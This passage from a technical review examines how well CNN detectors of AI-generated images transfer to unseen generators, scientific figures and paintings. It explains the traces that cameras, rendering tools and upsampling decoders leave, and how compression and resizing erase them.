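Two further tests used fakes from outside the collection. NVIDIA released StyleGAN2 after the researchers had written the paper, and the unchanged detector reached an AP of 99.1 on it. The researchers also tested it on 1,000 real and 1,000 StyleGAN faces from a website that stores them as JPEGs. Accuracy was 83.6% on crops at the original size and 74.9% when they shrank the images first.

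### Why the detector transferred

Every test generator except DeepFake starts from a small grid of numbers and alternates convolution, which applies sliding filters, with upsampling, which enlarges the grid and leaves regular traces in the image. DeepFake also produces a face with a neural network, but then resizes it, blends it into a real video frame and compresses the result. The tests therefore varied the generators' training data, training method and purpose much more than their basic construction.

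Wang and colleagues also tested how well a detector works when it can learn only from traces of a generator's structure. They fitted a separate network with the structure of ProGAN's generator to each of 44,000 photographs until it reproduced the picture. A detector trained on these copies, without any GAN images, reached an AP of 100 on StarGAN and 98.2 on CRN but only 49.0 on GauGAN, and its mean AP was 70.3. Some of the evidence a detector uses comes from the structure of the network, but the detector trained on actual ProGAN images had more to learn from.

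Training on ProGAN also helped. A detector trained on 400,000 BigGAN images and a similar number of photographs had a mean AP of 83.9, even with its score of 100 on BigGAN images included. A replication, *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021), trained detectors on StyleGAN2 images and concluded that the results depend on the training generator. It suggests that ProGAN, an older generator, may have more in common with the older designs in the test.

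Wang and colleagues put "for now" in their title because of two worries. GAN training stops before the generator can consistently fool the network that judges it, and they warned that a generator that could do so might leave nothing to detect. A forger also needs only one picture that gets past the detector and can discard the rest.

ProGAN is still a common source of training images, though few people now use it to make fakes. According to *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026), the standard test is still to train a detector on images from one generator, typically ProGAN, and test it on images from 19 generators it has not seen.

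### The same recipe trained on Stable Diffusion

Diffusion models soon replaced GANs as the main source of generated images, and benchmarks began to include them. *GenImage* (2023) contains images from eight generators: BigGAN, Midjourney, three closely related models (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong) and three other diffusion models (ADM, GLIDE and VQDM). *GenImage* trained a ResNet-50 on each generator in turn and tested it on all eight. Each detector did best on its own generator. Transfer was good among the three related models and poorest for Midjourney. *LaRE²* (2024) ran the same test with two detectors designed for diffusion images. They did poorly on the other seven generators when trained on BigGAN, and transferred better when trained on diffusion models.

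Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trained Wang and colleagues' method, now known as CNNSpot, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on this benchmark. Its balanced accuracy was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 99.6% on version 1.5 and 98.5% on Wukong, but 61.0% on Midjourney, 53.0% on BigGAN, 52.2% on GLIDE, 50.7% on ADM and 50.1% on VQDM.

CNNSpot's published average over the eight generators is 70.6%, but it is nearly perfect on three of them and close to guessing on the other five.

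The calculation used for ENet's missed renderings can also estimate the share of ADM fakes that CNNSpot caught. In the test on its training generator, CNNSpot accepted at least 99.6% of the photographs as real. If it accepted 99.6% of the photographs in the ADM test, it caught about 1.8% of the fakes, and if it accepted all of them, it caught about 1.4%.

Other researchers have designed CNN detectors to transfer better to unseen generators. NPR measures relations between neighbouring pixels, FreqNet works on the frequency content of an image, Gram-Net relies on texture, and SAFE alters its training images in ways that preserve fine traces. LaDeDa comes from a study of fakes found on social media. Zhou and colleagues trained all of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next table groups the GenImage results and adds Chameleon, an in-the-wild set. All figures are percentages.

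| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (seen) | SD 1.5 and Wukong | Mean of the other five generators | Chameleon: real images accepted | Chameleon: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.8 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 97.9 | 12.8 |
| Gram-Net | 98.9 | 97.4 | 62.1 | 99.2 | 4.4 |
| NPR | 99.6 | 98.9 | 74.6 | 99.9 | 4.6 |
| SAFE | 96.4 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 99.3 | 4.6 |
| FreqNet | 95.0 | 94.3 | 77.6 | 98.5 | 9.0 |
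| LaDeDa | 87.6 | 84.6 | 55.8 | 99.4 | 1.5 |

NPR, SAFE and FreqNet improve on CNNSpot by more than 20 points on the five dissimilar generators, but they catch fewer fakes than CNNSpot on Chameleon. Their advantage depends on fine pixel detail, which posting and reposting often destroy, so a gain on clean benchmark files may disappear on images from websites.

A direct test on another collection supports this. NPR caught 74.9% of the original fakes but only 0.2% after the images had passed through a social media app, and SAFE fell from 79.2% to 0.9%. Both correctly classified more than 99% of the real images that had passed through the app as real.

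One specialised detector, DDA, did much better on Chameleon, correctly identifying 70.8% of the fakes and 94.0% of the real images. It isn't directly comparable, because it builds on a pretrained vision model and Zhou and colleagues used the published version, already trained on closely matched pairs of real and fake images. Simple classifiers on top of newer pretrained models did even better.

Zhou and colleagues report two more social media collections, WildRF and CommunityAI, where CNNSpot caught 29.0% and 11.2% of the fakes. For a third, SocialRF, the published share of fakes caught by each specialised detector is almost identical to its average on CommunityAI. That looks like a copying error, so the SocialRF figures are best ignored.

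Training on a newer generator does not solve the problem. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained detectors on 2,000 photographs and 2,000 high-resolution images from Stable Diffusion 3. NPR, SAFE and the older frequency-based CNN F3Net averaged only 61% to 62% over eleven test sets.

### Scientific figures and paintings

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, tested detection on diagrams and charts from research papers instead of photographs. Software agents read openly licensed papers, wrote a detailed prompt for each figure and had Nano Banana Pro (Google's image generator) or GPT-image-1.5 (OpenAI's) draw a new version. Another agent scored the new versions and rejected weak ones. The collection holds 72,965 real and 150,807 generated figures.

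To remove easy clues, the researchers saved every image as a PNG, resized each fake to match its original, cropped the blank margins that GPT-image-1.5 adds and simplified the colours of the diagrams. They also kept all figures from each paper together in either the training set or the test set.

Existing detectors were almost useless without retraining. CNNSpot accepted 99.6% of the real figures but caught only 2.7% of the fakes. Both the generator and the subject were different from those in training, because these detectors had trained mainly on real and fake photographs.

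In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues changed only the generator, training nine detectors on figures from either Nano Banana Pro or GPT-image-1.5 and testing them on figures from both. After training on Nano Banana Pro, the detectors caught an average of 83.3% of its figures and 48.7% of those by GPT-image-1.5. After training on GPT-image-1.5, they caught 87.5% of its figures and 26.1% of Nano Banana Pro's. These are shares of fakes caught, so they can fall well below 50%.

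Most detectors trained on both generators did reasonably well on both. CNNSpot caught 78.8% of the GPT figures and 73.9% of the Nano Banana ones. PatchFor, which judges small patches of an image, caught 95.1% of the GPT figures but only 11.6% of the Nano Banana ones, so including a generator in the training set does not guarantee that the network learns to recognise it. Because these detectors were trained on both generators, the results don't show how they would do on a third.

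Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, ran a similar test on paintings. They trained detectors on human art and on pictures from two older diffusion models, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the detectors on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different internal design. Software wrote descriptions of 10,000 human paintings, and the generator made a new picture from each description, so the human and artificial pictures had similar subjects and styles.

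The researchers froze the filters of five pretrained networks, four of them CNNs, and trained only a final layer to detect fakes. The results show how pretrained features transfer, and a CNN with all its layers trained for the task might behave differently.

Balanced accuracy fell by 21 to 26 points. The best network, CLIP, dropped from 99.7% to 78.3%, and the weakest, ResNet-18, from 92.6% to 66.9%. The networks missed 43% to 58% of the new pictures. Their false alarm rates stayed between 0.2% and 8%, almost the same as on the older generators.

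On average, the five networks detected 76% of the artificial pictures in the style of Japanese ukiyo-e prints, which have flat colours and bold outlines, but only 34% of those in the style of Realism.

### Most of the errors are missed fakes

The next table compares tests from four of these studies, with balanced accuracies in percent. For the scientific figures, each accuracy is the average of the published rates for real figures and for one generator's fakes.

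| Study | Detector and training source | Unseen source | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Unseen fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozzolino and colleagues | Xception, StarGAN | Glow | 100.0 | 50.0 | about 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CNNSpot, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ADM | 99.8 | 50.7 | under 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CNNSpot, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Chameleon | 99.8 | 55.4 | 12.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | CNNSpot, Nano Banana Pro | GPT-image-1.5 | 88.6 | 69.4 | 40.0 |
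| Hu and colleagues | CNNSpot, GPT-image-1.5 | Nano Banana Pro | 87.9 | 54.5 | 11.1 |
| Thakur and colleagues | ResNet-50 with fixed filters, two older diffusion models | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 96.4 | 71.3 | 46.2 |

In every row with published rates for real images, the detector labelled more than 96% of them as real. The loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from fakes that it also labels as real, probably because the network has learned to recognise its training fakes and labels everything else real.

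This makes a verdict of "fake" much more informative than a verdict of "real". Suppose half the images in a collection are fake and CNNSpot performs as it did on Chameleon. Out of 100 real and 100 fake images, it flags about 2 real ones and 13 fakes, so roughly 86% of the flagged images are fake. It passes about 98 real images and 87 fakes, so 47% of the images it calls real are fake, only slightly below the 50% in the whole collection.

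Some detectors make the opposite error and label real images as fake. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Effort, which adapts a pretrained vision model, caught 78.2% of the Chameleon fakes but recognized only 39.4% of the real images as real. On WildRF it recognized only 17.9% of the real images. Unfamiliar photographs can therefore cause errors too, as they did for NcgNet when Xu and colleagues changed its test photographs.

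### Some unseen generators are much easier than others

A generator's age or family only roughly predicts how well a detector will transfer to it. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors on ten newer autoregressive and diffusion models. NPR, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 96.8% on the diffusion model FLUX and 94.7% on the autoregressive model LlamaGen, but 49.5% on three versions of Janus, which is also autoregressive. CNNSpot scored between 50% and 67% on all ten.

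In one test, however, CNNSpot scored 99.0% on images from GPT-4o and 98.5% on images from Nano Banana, two generators released years after its training source. On FLUX-Pro it scored 53.5%. The real and fake images in that test had matching file formats. In a second version, with images heavily degraded to erase fine traces, CNNSpot fell to about 50% on all nine generators. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the high scores. The cause could be a trace that these generators share with Stable Diffusion, or a leftover difference in how the files were prepared.

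*REALIS* (2026) likewise reports that transfer varies strongly with the generator, and that inclusion in the training set does not explain why some generators are harder to detect than others. Playground v2.5, which supplied no training images, was easier to detect than several generators that supplied some. Most detectors failed on Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, but FreqNet, which was weak on many of the other generators, had the highest AUC on Kandinsky 5. The ranking of detectors can therefore depend on which generators are tested.

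Benchmark scores can also overstate how well detectors work on other images. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that the best detector trained in the GenImage setting reached 99.62% on the standard benchmark, but most existing detectors scored between 46% and 75% on images collected in the wild.

The newest generators are somewhat harder to detect than the rest, at least for recent detectors. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained four existing detectors and their own, then tested all five on 33 generators. On the 14 released after December 2024, among them GPT-Image-2, Midjourney v7 and Seedream 5.0, the detectors' mean AUC ranged from 0.825 to 0.934. Four of the five scored between 0.02 and 0.06 lower on these 14 than on the full set, and the fifth scored about the same.

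A detector with an AUC that high can still miss many fakes at a fixed threshold. In Thakur and colleagues' test, CLIP had an AUC of 0.966 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but missed 43% of them.

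## The traces that cameras, rendering tools and image generators leave

A detector works on images from an unseen source only if they share some traces with the fakes it was trained on. Traces come from the steps a camera, rendering tool or neural network uses to produce pixel values, and some follow from simple arithmetic.

### Cameras

A camera sensor is a grid of cells that convert light into electric charge. No two cells come out of the factory quite equal, so each multiplies the light it receives by its own constant:

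recorded value = light × (1 + k) + random noise

A camera sensor cell that is 1% too sensitive records 101 where 100 would be right, and it makes the same 1% error in every photograph. Forensic examiners call the pattern of these errors across the sensor photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) and use it to match a photograph to one particular device. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* that photographs also contain marks common to all cameras of one model, which come from the processing inside the camera.

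Colour interpolation is part of that processing. The cells measure only brightness, so the manufacturer covers each with a red, green or blue filter, usually in a repeating two-by-two tile with two green cells, one red and one blue. The camera estimates the two missing colours of each pixel from the neighbouring cells. Two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are therefore estimates, and they alternate with the measured values in a regular pattern. Sharpening, noise reduction and JPEG compression follow, with settings that differ between camera models.

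### Rendering tools

A rendering tool has no sensor or colour filters, and its traces start with how it simulates light. Photorealistic tools typically send many random light paths through the scene for each pixel and average the results. The average is slightly off, which leaves grain in the image, and halving the error takes four times as many paths. The grain is usually worst in dim corners and soft shadows, where few paths reach a light source. It depends on how hard the light in the scene is to simulate, unlike sensor noise, which depends on how much light reaches each cell.

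Most artists stop rendering before the grain disappears and run a denoiser, often a neural network, which estimates the clean picture from the grainy one and from the tool's data on the surfaces in it. Denoising leaves very smooth areas and can wipe out faint texture. The formulas for how wood, metal or skin reflect light also add regularities, as do the image textures an artist repeats across a wall.

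Many of these steps depend on the user. The same tool can produce a grainy picture or a heavily denoised one, so a rendering tool may not have one stable fingerprint as a sensor does. The fingerprint experiments below used cameras and neural networks, so the evidence for rendering tools is indirect. The detectors of Quan and colleagues transferred fairly well between Corona and V-Ray but badly between Corona and Artlantis, which suggests that some tools share traces.

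### How upsampling copies coarse detail into fine detail

Image generators often double their grid of numbers with a transposed convolution, which inserts a zero after each value and then runs a filter over the result to fill the gaps. Zhang and colleagues proved how the zeros change the spectrum, using only the one-dimensional case.

Take a signal x with N values. Its Fourier transform measures how strongly a wave with k cycles across the signal contributes:

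X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−i2πkn/N), summed over n = 0 to N − 1

After the zeros go in, the signal has 2N values, and the old value x(n) sits at position 2n. Zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new transform is

X′(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−i2πk(2n)/(2N)) = Σ x(n) · e^(−i2πkn/N)

For k below N, this is X(k), the old spectrum. For k = N + j, the exponential gains a factor e^(−i2πn), which equals 1 for every whole number n, so X′(N + j) = X(j) and the old spectrum appears twice. Waves with k near N alternate from one value to the next, which is the fastest change possible in a signal of 2N values. The smooth content of the small signal therefore also appears as the finest detail in the large one.

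A constant signal makes this visible. Inserting zeros into 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the sum of two parts:

- a constant ½, which is the original content
- an alternation of +½ and −½, which is the copy

The filter should now remove the alternation. A filter with weights [1, 1, 1] adds each value to its two neighbours. At an original position the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and at an inserted position it is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so away from the ends the output is 1, 2, 1, 2, and the flat input has become striped. With [1, 1, 1, 1], every sum covers two ones and two zeros, so the output is 2, 2, 2, 2.

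*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the same effect as painting. Each input value paints a stretch of the output, and the paint overlaps unevenly when the filter's length is not divisible by the stride, the distance between neighbouring strokes. With the stride of 2 used here, a filter of length 4 overlaps evenly and one of length 3 does not. In an image, the uneven overlaps along rows and columns multiply, so the length-3 filter produces a checkerboard in which the most heavily painted spots get four times as much paint as the least.

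Even overlap does not guarantee an output without a checkerboard, because the network learns the weights. For a constant input and a stride of 2, the output alternates between the sum of the odd-numbered weights and the sum of the even-numbered ones. If training changed the weights from [1, 1, 1, 1] to [0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0], the output would alternate between 1.9 and 2.1. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap often learn such filters. They also saw the checkerboard in generators with random weights, so the method of enlargement produces it even without training.

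### What the filter leaves behind

A network can avoid the checkerboard by first enlarging the grid by copying each value into the gap beside it, and only then applying a learned filter. Copying is the same as inserting zeros and applying the fixed filter [1, 1], whose two sums are equal, so a flat input stays flat whatever the network learns later. When Odena and colleagues used this method in every layer, the checkerboard disappeared. When they used a transposed convolution in only the last layer, a pattern with a period of two pixels remained. Transposed convolutions in the last two layers left patterns with periods of two and four pixels.

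Real images are not flat, though, and copying only partly suppresses the rest of the duplicate spectrum. If a wave repeats every P values in the small signal, its duplicate after copying is tan(π/(2P)) times as strong as the wave. The ratio is 20% for a slow wave with P = 8 and 58% for a fast one with P = 3. Further smoothing weakens the duplicate but can blur the picture, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

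For the matching experiment, in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom pictures. One version enlarged by copying alone, and the other two smoothed the copies with a fixed filter. For each version, they trained a linear classifier, which only weights and adds its inputs, on the strengths of an image's frequencies. The table lists each classifier's accuracy beside the calculated strength of the duplicates from one enlargement step.

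| Smoothing after copying | Duplicate of a slow wave (P = 8) | Duplicate of a fast wave (P = 3) | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 58% | 98.2% |
| [1, 2, 1] | 0.8% | 19% | 86.0% |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 0.03% | 6% | 84.2% |

The linear classifier's accuracy fell as the duplicates weakened, but stayed above chance. For the smoothest version, it still relied on a grid of frequencies. A small CNN separated real and generated images perfectly for all three versions. StyleGAN's faces are larger, at 1,024 pixels wide, and go through more enlargement steps. On these, even the linear classifier was perfect when it used frequencies, but it reached only 75.8% on raw pixels.

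### One layer can change the evidence

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, asked whether such traces are unavoidable. Earlier studies had found that the spectra of generated images stay too strong at the highest frequencies, where those of photographs fade. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes one such study, in which Durall and colleagues attributed the distortion to the enlargement steps and proposed penalising it with an extra term in the generator's loss. Frank and colleagues tried a similar penalty, but it either had no effect or made training collapse.

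Chandrasegaran and colleagues changed only the last enlargement step of three GANs. Across 39 experiments, every version that inserted zeros in that step showed the excess. Of the 24 that copied or interpolated values instead, 22 matched the spectrum of the real faces. Image quality stayed about the same.

Then they trained a simple classifier on the highest frequencies of images from the original GANs. It failed to recognise images from the altered GANs as fake. The altered GANs were in effect an unseen source, even though they had the same training method and training photographs as the originals and nearly the same structure.

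These results seem to conflict with those of Frank and colleagues, who found a strong trace after copying, but the two groups measured different things. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged the spectrum over rings of equal frequency and compared the curves by eye. A ring average can look normal while narrow peaks remain at a few points on the ring, and a classifier with access to every frequency can use those peaks.

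### The decoders of diffusion and autoregressive models

Stable Diffusion and similar generators remove noise from a compressed representation rather than from pixels, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the result into an image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1 works on a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, which is 16,384 numbers instead of the picture's 786,432. The decoder enlarges this grid eightfold in each direction, so the arithmetic of upsampling applies to it too.

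Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, examined three such models. They removed the visible content from 1,000 images from each model and averaged the spectra of what remained. Two models had decoders that enlarge fourfold, and their spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel, a sign of a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The third enlarges eightfold and had peaks at multiples of 1/8. The two fourfold models had nearly the same spectrum, although one was trained on everyday objects and the other on celebrity faces.

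Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied editing tools that redraw one part of a photograph but pass the whole picture through the encoder, which compresses it, and the decoder. The spectrum changes even in the parts that the tool does not redraw. Encoding and decoding alone accounted for 97% of this change, and the diffusion process added less than 2%.

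Encoding and decoding an image also weakens its sensor noise. The network learns to keep the squared error of its reconstructions small, which it does best by outputting the average of all the images that would fit the compressed version. The compressed version has too few numbers to store random grain, so the averaging removes most of it. The decoder therefore removes part of the camera's pattern as well as adding its own.

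Token-based autoregressive generators also end in a decoder. An encoder learns a fixed list of codes, or tokens, each standing for a small piece of image content. A second network generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, and the decoder turns the tokens into pixels. Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini both work this way. Corvi and colleagues found similar spectral peaks in images from both, although the two were trained on different collections and only DALL·E Mini takes a text prompt.

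*On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, found strong peaks in GLIDE, Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and every GAN it examined. The peaks were much weaker in ADM and DALL·E 2, which do not use a decoder like Stable Diffusion's.

### Estimating a fingerprint

A trace too faint to see in one image shows up in the average of many. The method of Marra and colleagues comes from PRNU analysis and has three steps:

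1. Run a denoising filter over each image and subtract the result, which leaves the noise residual.
2. Average the residuals of many images from one source. Each residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint and random remains of the content. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of images, about 23-fold for 512 images, while the fixed part stays.
3. To test a new image, compute its residual and correlate it with the fingerprint. Both patterns are shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to the same length, then multiplied pixel by pixel, and the products are summed. Unrelated patterns give a value near zero.

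The researchers first compared a CycleGAN that turns oranges into apples with a ProGAN that generates kitchens. Correlation with the right fingerprint separated their images almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.990 and 0.998. CycleGAN's fingerprint was more than four times as strong. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since CycleGAN enlarges with transposed convolutions and ProGAN by copying, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

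A larger test had 22 sources: nine CycleGANs, six ProGANs, one StarGAN in five settings, and two Nikon cameras. Assigning each image to the nearest fingerprint was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for guessing. Most mistakes were between two StarGAN settings, "male" and "smiling", which use the same generator weights. Residuals also correlated weakly with the fingerprints of other models of the same design. Fingerprints therefore seem to depend partly on the design and partly on the individual trained network.

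Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, tested how small a difference between two GANs can be and still be detectable in their images. They trained a CNN to identify an image as a real photograph or as the output of a particular GAN. In each experiment they varied only one thing about the GANs. The table compares the CNN's accuracy with that of Marra and colleagues' averaging method.

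| What differed between the GANs | CNN, faces | CNN, bedrooms | Averaged residuals, faces | Averaged residuals, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design (four kinds of GAN) | 99.4% | 98.6% | 86.6% | 67.8% |
| Training photographs | 99.5% | 97.7% | 92.3% | 70.6% |
| Random starting weights | 99.1% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 69.7% |

ProGANs could be told apart even when their training sets differed by a single photograph out of 100,000. Two with the same starting weights and the same data were indistinguishable, as expected. A tiny change early in training probably alters all the later steps, so the finished networks have different weights although their pictures look equally good.

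The fingerprint is also present in coarser detail. Yu and colleagues shrank the images from 128 to 32 pixels a side, and a CNN trained on the small versions still identified the correct source, out of eleven, for 95.5% of the faces. At 8 pixels, accuracy fell to 67.4%, still far above the 9% expected from guessing.

### A good fingerprint makes a poor general detector

A fingerprint that changes with the starting weights is very precise evidence for an examiner who suspects a particular generator and can obtain images from it. The same precision is a handicap in blind detection, because a trace that singles out one trained network is by definition missing from the others, and a detector that relies on it will fail on them. Yu and colleagues' classifier will also misclassify any image from a generator outside its list, because it can only assign an image to one of the known GANs or label it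 real.

In *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues tried to turn this reasoning into a remedy by removing part of the fingerprint before training. Neighbouring values in a noise residual are correlated in a way that differs between generators, and whitening cancels this correlation. For example, if each value equals 0.8 times its left neighbour plus a fresh random number, subtracting 0.8 times the left neighbour leaves only the random numbers. The paper's method measures the correlations within small patches of a residual and computes a filter of 32 by 32 weights that cancels them in all directions.

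In one experiment, a CNN was trained on 600 photographs and 600 images from one of nine diffusion generators, then tested on the other eight. The experiment was repeated 20 times. Using residuals instead of pixels raised the average accuracy on unseen generators by 3.7 points, and using whitened residuals raised it by 12.6. The gain was 31.8 points for the detector trained on DALL·E 2 and 19.9 for the one trained on DALL·E 3.

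Adobe Firefly and GLIDE remained difficult. Whitening moved the statistics of most generators close to one another and away from those of the photographs, but these two were outliers. Firefly's spectrum has unusually many peaks and GLIDE's has unusually few. All the photographs came from the narrow RAISE archive, so the clear separation of real from fake might partly reflect peculiarities of RAISE.

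### Traces that a family shares

Generators that use the same decoder, or closely related ones, leave similar traces. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same decoder, which probably explains why CNNSpot, trained on images from version 1.4, was almost as accurate on images from 1.5.

In a 2022 study, Corvi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images from Latent Diffusion, the research model from which Stable Diffusion developed, and tested it on resized and compressed images. The detector was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion, but 52.9% on ADM and 50.4% on DALL·E 2. Its AUC was 0.97 on both token-based generators, Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, but only 0.82 on ADM, although ADM is a diffusion model like Latent Diffusion and they are not. Latent Diffusion's decoder is derived from the one in the token-based generators, so the type of decoder seems to predict transfer better than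 the type of generator. GLIDE is a partial exception, because it has no such decoder and the AUC on its images was still 0.96.

A detector that has learned the trace of Stable Diffusion's decoder also has a fair chance of recognizing images from the model's many adaptations, as long as they keep that decoder.

### What compression and resizing erase

Fingerprint studies mostly use files straight from the generator, whereas images on the internet have usually gone through compression and resizing.

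JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency values and rounds them, most coarsely for fine detail. The rounding removes faint high-frequency patterns. It also adds a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, because the rounding errors don't match at the borders between blocks. A decoder that upsamples eightfold leaves a trace with the same period, so the two can be confused. Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression completely hid the original trace of Stable Diffusion.

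A generator can reproduce the JPEG pattern even when its output has not been compressed. In the same study, two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs compressed at quality 75 reproduced the eight-pixel grid. The same two kinds of model did not reproduce it when trained on a different collection, in which the grid was barely visible.

Resizing an image changes the frequency of any periodic trace in it. A pattern that repeats every four pixels repeats every 3.2 after the image shrinks to 80% of its size, so its peak moves from 0.25 to about 0.31 cycles per pixel. A classifier that relies on a peak at 0.25 will miss it, and if each image has shrunk by a different factor, the peaks will be at different frequencies. Interpolation during resizing also smooths away some fine detail.

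How much of a trace survives depends on the strength of the processing. When Marra and colleagues compressed their GAN images lightly, at quality 95, the share of correct attributions fell only from 90.3% to 90.1%. Yu and colleagues used much harsher settings on the faces from their eleven sources, then trained the CNN further on images with the same kind of damage.

| Change to the test images | Accuracy without further training | Accuracy after further training |
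|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | – |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 to 75 | 8.8% | 88.0% |
| Added random noise | 9.1% | 93.0% |
| Blur | 49.6% | 97.2% |
| Cropping, then enlarging to the old size | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| New lighting on the face | 94.0% | 98.7% |

Compression and noise reduced the CNN's accuracy to chance. Accuracy recovered after further training, which shows that the processing had hidden the fingerprint without destroying it. But this recovery depends on knowing the kind of damage in advance. When the researchers combined all five kinds at random, accuracy recovered only to 72.6%.

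Detectors also differ in how well they withstand resizing and compression. In the 2022 study by Corvi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier, trained on ProGAN, had an AUC of 0.992 on untouched ProGAN images but 0.485, no better than chance, after resizing and compression. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images had an AUC of 1.00 on both sets, so it must have relied on evidence other than the exact positions of spectral peaks.

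### Is any trace common to all generators?

The argument that image generators leave a common trace is based on how they are built. Wang and colleagues argued that the generators of their time shared "some common systematic flaws" because they all enlarged small grids and filtered the result. Frank and colleagues expected their method to keep working because a generator that avoided enlargement would have to work at full size from the start, which they considered infeasible.

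Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with AutoGAN, a program that is built like a GAN generator but learns only to reproduce the photograph it receives. Its output is therefore a copy of the photograph with upsampling traces. A spectrum classifier trained only on horse photographs and their AutoGAN copies averaged 94.0% accuracy across all 14 kinds of CycleGAN picture. In Wang and colleagues' tests on their own collection, the method's AP was 100 on CycleGAN and StarGAN, whose generators AutoGAN imitates, but only 61.0 on GauGAN and 39.0 on DeepFake.

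Tanaka, Shiota and Kiya (2021), in *A universal detector of CNN-generated images using properties of checkerboard artifacts*, got similarly mixed results with a different method. They cut many random squares from one image's residual and added up their spectra. A periodic pattern has peaks at the same frequencies in every square, while the content varies, so the sum brings out the peaks. A classifier trained on such spectra from ProGAN had a higher AP than Wang and colleagues' detector on BigGAN (94.3 against 88.2), but a much lower one on IMLE (62.3 against 99.4).

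StyleGAN3 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that generators leave peaks in the spectrum. NVIDIA designed it to avoid aliasing, the spectral duplicates that upsampling creates. Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier, trained on ProGAN, had an AUC of 0.044 on it, so when comparing a photograph with a StyleGAN3 image, it almost always gave the photograph the higher fake score. One possible reason is that the photographs in that test were JPEG files with a periodic grid, while the StyleGAN3 images were uncompressed. StyleGAN3 removed one trace but left others that the heavily augmented ResNet-50 could detect. On the same images, the ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.995, and 0.944 after both classes were resized and compressed.

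The remaining traces may be statistical. In photographs, power falls to roughly a quarter each time the spatial frequency doubles. Corvi and colleagues (2023) compared generated images with the photographs used to train each generator. The generated images departed from this pattern at middle and high frequencies, most often because they contained too little detail there. The size of the departures and the frequencies where they occur differ between generators. For one collection of faces, the generated and real spectra nearly matched, probably because the photographs themselves had been interpolated. The group still found some kind of trace from every generator they tested.

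A newer approach tests how images change when a second neural network restores, sharpens or denoises them. *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* argues that upsampling traces don't carry over from GANs to diffusion models, but that images from both change differently from photographs under this processing. Its detector compares each image with five processed versions. Trained on ProGAN, it averaged 95.7% accuracy over 19 test sets, but its accuracy on ADM was only 76.3%. A large pretrained vision model makes the comparison, so it is unclear from the average how much the changes themselves contribute. The claim about upsampling traces is also too strong, because the spectra of Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion do contain upsampling peaks. The positions of these peaks depend on the decoder's enlargement factor, so they may be at different frequencies from a GAN's.

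A detector could also look for traces that every photograph should have, such as sensor noise and the alternation between measured and estimated colour values left by colour interpolation. Renderings and generated images don't naturally contain these traces, so their absence would be common to fakes from all sources. But shrinking a photograph mixes the measured and estimated values together, and strong compression removes much of the sensor noise, so a genuine photograph from a social media site can also fail the test.

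## What a CNN learns when it has seen only one source of fakes

Even if fakes from every source share some trace, a CNN trained on one source may never learn to use it. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, and any difference between the training fakes and the photographs can serve that purpose, even one that fakes from other sources lack. Once the network scores the training fakes near 1 and the photographs near 0, little loss remains to make it learn another difference.

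### A detector with two measurements

Suppose a detector measures two traces in each image. The source trace is a strong pattern that only the training generator leaves, and the shared trace is a weaker pattern that all generators leave. Photographs contain neither, so both measurements are 0. In every training fake, the source trace measures 4 and the shared trace measures 1. The detector combines them as

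z = u · (source trace) + v · (shared trace) − t

and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so an image with a positive z scores above 0.5 and counts as fake.

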